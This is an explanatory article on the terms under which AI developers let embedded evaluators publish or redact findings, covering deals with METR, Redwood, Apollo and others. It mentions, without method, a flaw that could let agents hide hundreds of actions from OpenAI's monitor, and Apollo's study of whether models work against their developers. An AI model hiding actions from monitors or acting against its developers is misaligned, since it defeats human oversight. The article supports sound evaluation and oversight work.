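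METR and Redwood accepted tighter restrictions in another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that it had done so. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

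### The autumn negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But in private, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly moved on.

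Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could choose their own methods and criteria, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. For new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

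Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, may have less freedom to publish than METR if Anthropic treats it as a new evaluator. Accenture also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, which worries critics and gives outsiders more reason to want reports that don't need Anthropic's approval. In September, Anthropic said it was still working out how Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would report its findings. The final terms don't appear to be public.

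OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions. These terms are more generous than the research clause OpenAI published in 2025 and the terms of the monitoring project that summer. Reuters also saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that can prevent the evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent.

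### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is the most detailed public example of the new terms. Apollo will publish two reports. One will cover whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and the other will cover testing, internal use and whether anyone would notice such behaviour. Apollo will explain its methods and conclusions, and list the questions it couldn't answer.

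The terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's summary, which thezvi quotes. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to hide data merely because doing so might spare it from looking bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

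Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it doesn't need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, though OpenAI could still ask to redact confidential details. If there are no logs and OpenAI refuses to confirm the account, Apollo can't publish it, but it can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

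This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a reason to keep sensitive matters out of writing. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Staff may also be cautious about what they say. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three have criticised the new agreements, arguing that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide things from outsiders.

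The other agreements differ. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. METR can set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor.

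### Why developers want control

Developers have secrets to protect. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that were expensive to develop, and its next client may be a competitor. A developer that let evaluators publish whatever they saw could also lose trade secret protection for those methods.

Evaluators can also leak secrets without publishing anything, because they remember what they have seen. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that restriction applied only to individuals, a large evaluator could send a different team to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, it would make qualified evaluators even harder to find. It would also rule out projects like the Frontier Risk Report, for which METR studied four developers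 at once, if METR had people embedded at more than one of them.

Security can justify a delay in publishing. If METR and Redwood had immediately published full details of how to hide an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitor, someone might have used the method before OpenAI fixed the flaw.

These arguments support redacting particular details while they are sensitive, but not vetoing a conclusion such as "the monitor can miss hundreds of actions", which would help a competitor or attacker very little without the method. However, someone who knows of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, if a way of rewarding a model taught it to hide its mistakes, an evaluator might be unable to explain the danger without describing the training method.

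### Why evaluators object

Favourable findings are less convincing when the developer controls the report. Suppose 20% of models have a certain dangerous fault, and an evaluation detects it in 80% of the models that have it, with no false alarms. If the evaluator controls its own report and doesn't mention the fault, the chance that the model has it falls from 20% to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.84).

Suppose developers secretly remove half of such findings. If a report lists no fault, there is then a 13% chance that the model has one (0.12 ÷ 0.92). If developers remove all of them, the chance remains 20%, so readers learn nothing from the report. Honest developers suffer too, because readers can't tell their clean reports from edited ones. Honest developers therefore have a selfish reason to give up control over what evaluators report.

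Evaluators do publish criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's analysis of how much AI was speeding up its research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. This shows that a developer can accept an unfavourable finding, but the public can't tell from published criticism how often other developers have suppressed one.

Even if an evaluator had full editorial control, the developer could choose a more agreeable one next time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers control the terms whether they pay evaluators or simply invite them in. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues belong to organisations with an interest in independent evaluation, but the law does currently give evaluators little leverage. California will officially recognise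 qualified evaluators under a law passed in September, but the law doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Those developers will no longer be able to respond to a critical report by refusing all outside evaluation, though they may still be able to look for a more lenient auditor.

### Terms between a veto and full control

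Several of the agreements let the developer remove information but allow the evaluator to tell readers something about what is missing.

| Agreement | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 research clause | Anything, by refusing approval | No right stated |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Non-public evidence | Whether any redactions were important to its conclusions |
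| Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information | An agreed description, and whether they failed to agree on one for anything important |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring project | The full report, and sensitive details in the summary | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo's embedded assessment | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |

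Marking redactions is the simplest improvement. A reader who sees that two paragraphs are missing from a section on monitoring knows to be cautious about that section, but can't tell whether the missing text named a server or gave evidence that the monitor failed. A statement from the evaluator about how important the missing text is would be more informative, though readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. They should trust it less if the evaluator depends on the developer for future work.

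A ban on redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable may be weaker in practice than it sounds. A developer can nearly always give another reason, such as security, and the public description of Apollo's terms doesn't specify who would settle a dispute. A neutral expert with access to the full text could decide whether the stated reason fits the passage. The contract could also require the developer to choose a reason from a short list for each redaction, so that readers could see how much of the report it had withheld as trade secrets.

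If a developer has 30 days to request redactions and silence counts as consent, it can't block a report by never answering. An expiry date on each redaction would eventually let readers see the evidence. For a security flaw, the redaction could end when an outsider has verified the fix, or after 90 days, a common deadline in security research. A training method may stay valuable for years, so a single deadline wouldn't suit every redaction. OpenAI's two-year limit exempts trade secrets for this reason, but a company that decides for itself what counts as a trade secret can make the exemption very wide.

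An evaluator's right to say that the developer refused approval is most useful when the developer can block an entire report. Suppose developers block every report that reveals the same model fault, while 30% of other reports remain unpublished for ordinary reasons. Readers who know that an evaluation took place but see no report should put the chance of a fault at about 42% (0.172 ÷ 0.412), roughly twice the original 20%. If the evaluator can add that the developer refused permission, readers can rule out ordinary delays and should raise their estimate further. But if the evaluation is confidential, nobody outside will know that a report is missing.

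A refusal could still have an innocent explanation, such as a flaw the developer hasn't had time to fix, so the evaluator should also be able to publish the date of the refusal and the developer's stated reason. A developer that cited security in January would then have to explain why it was still refusing in December.

None of these terms would expose the kind of softening that the Hugging Face researchers described, because they chose to soften their work themselves. To help with this, the evaluator could give its first draft to a neutral reviewer before the developer sees it. The reviewer could compare the draft with the published report and state publicly whether any conclusion had become weaker, without revealing the developer's secrets. The evaluator might still soften its first draft, but it could no longer quietly weaken a conclusion after hearing the developer's objections.
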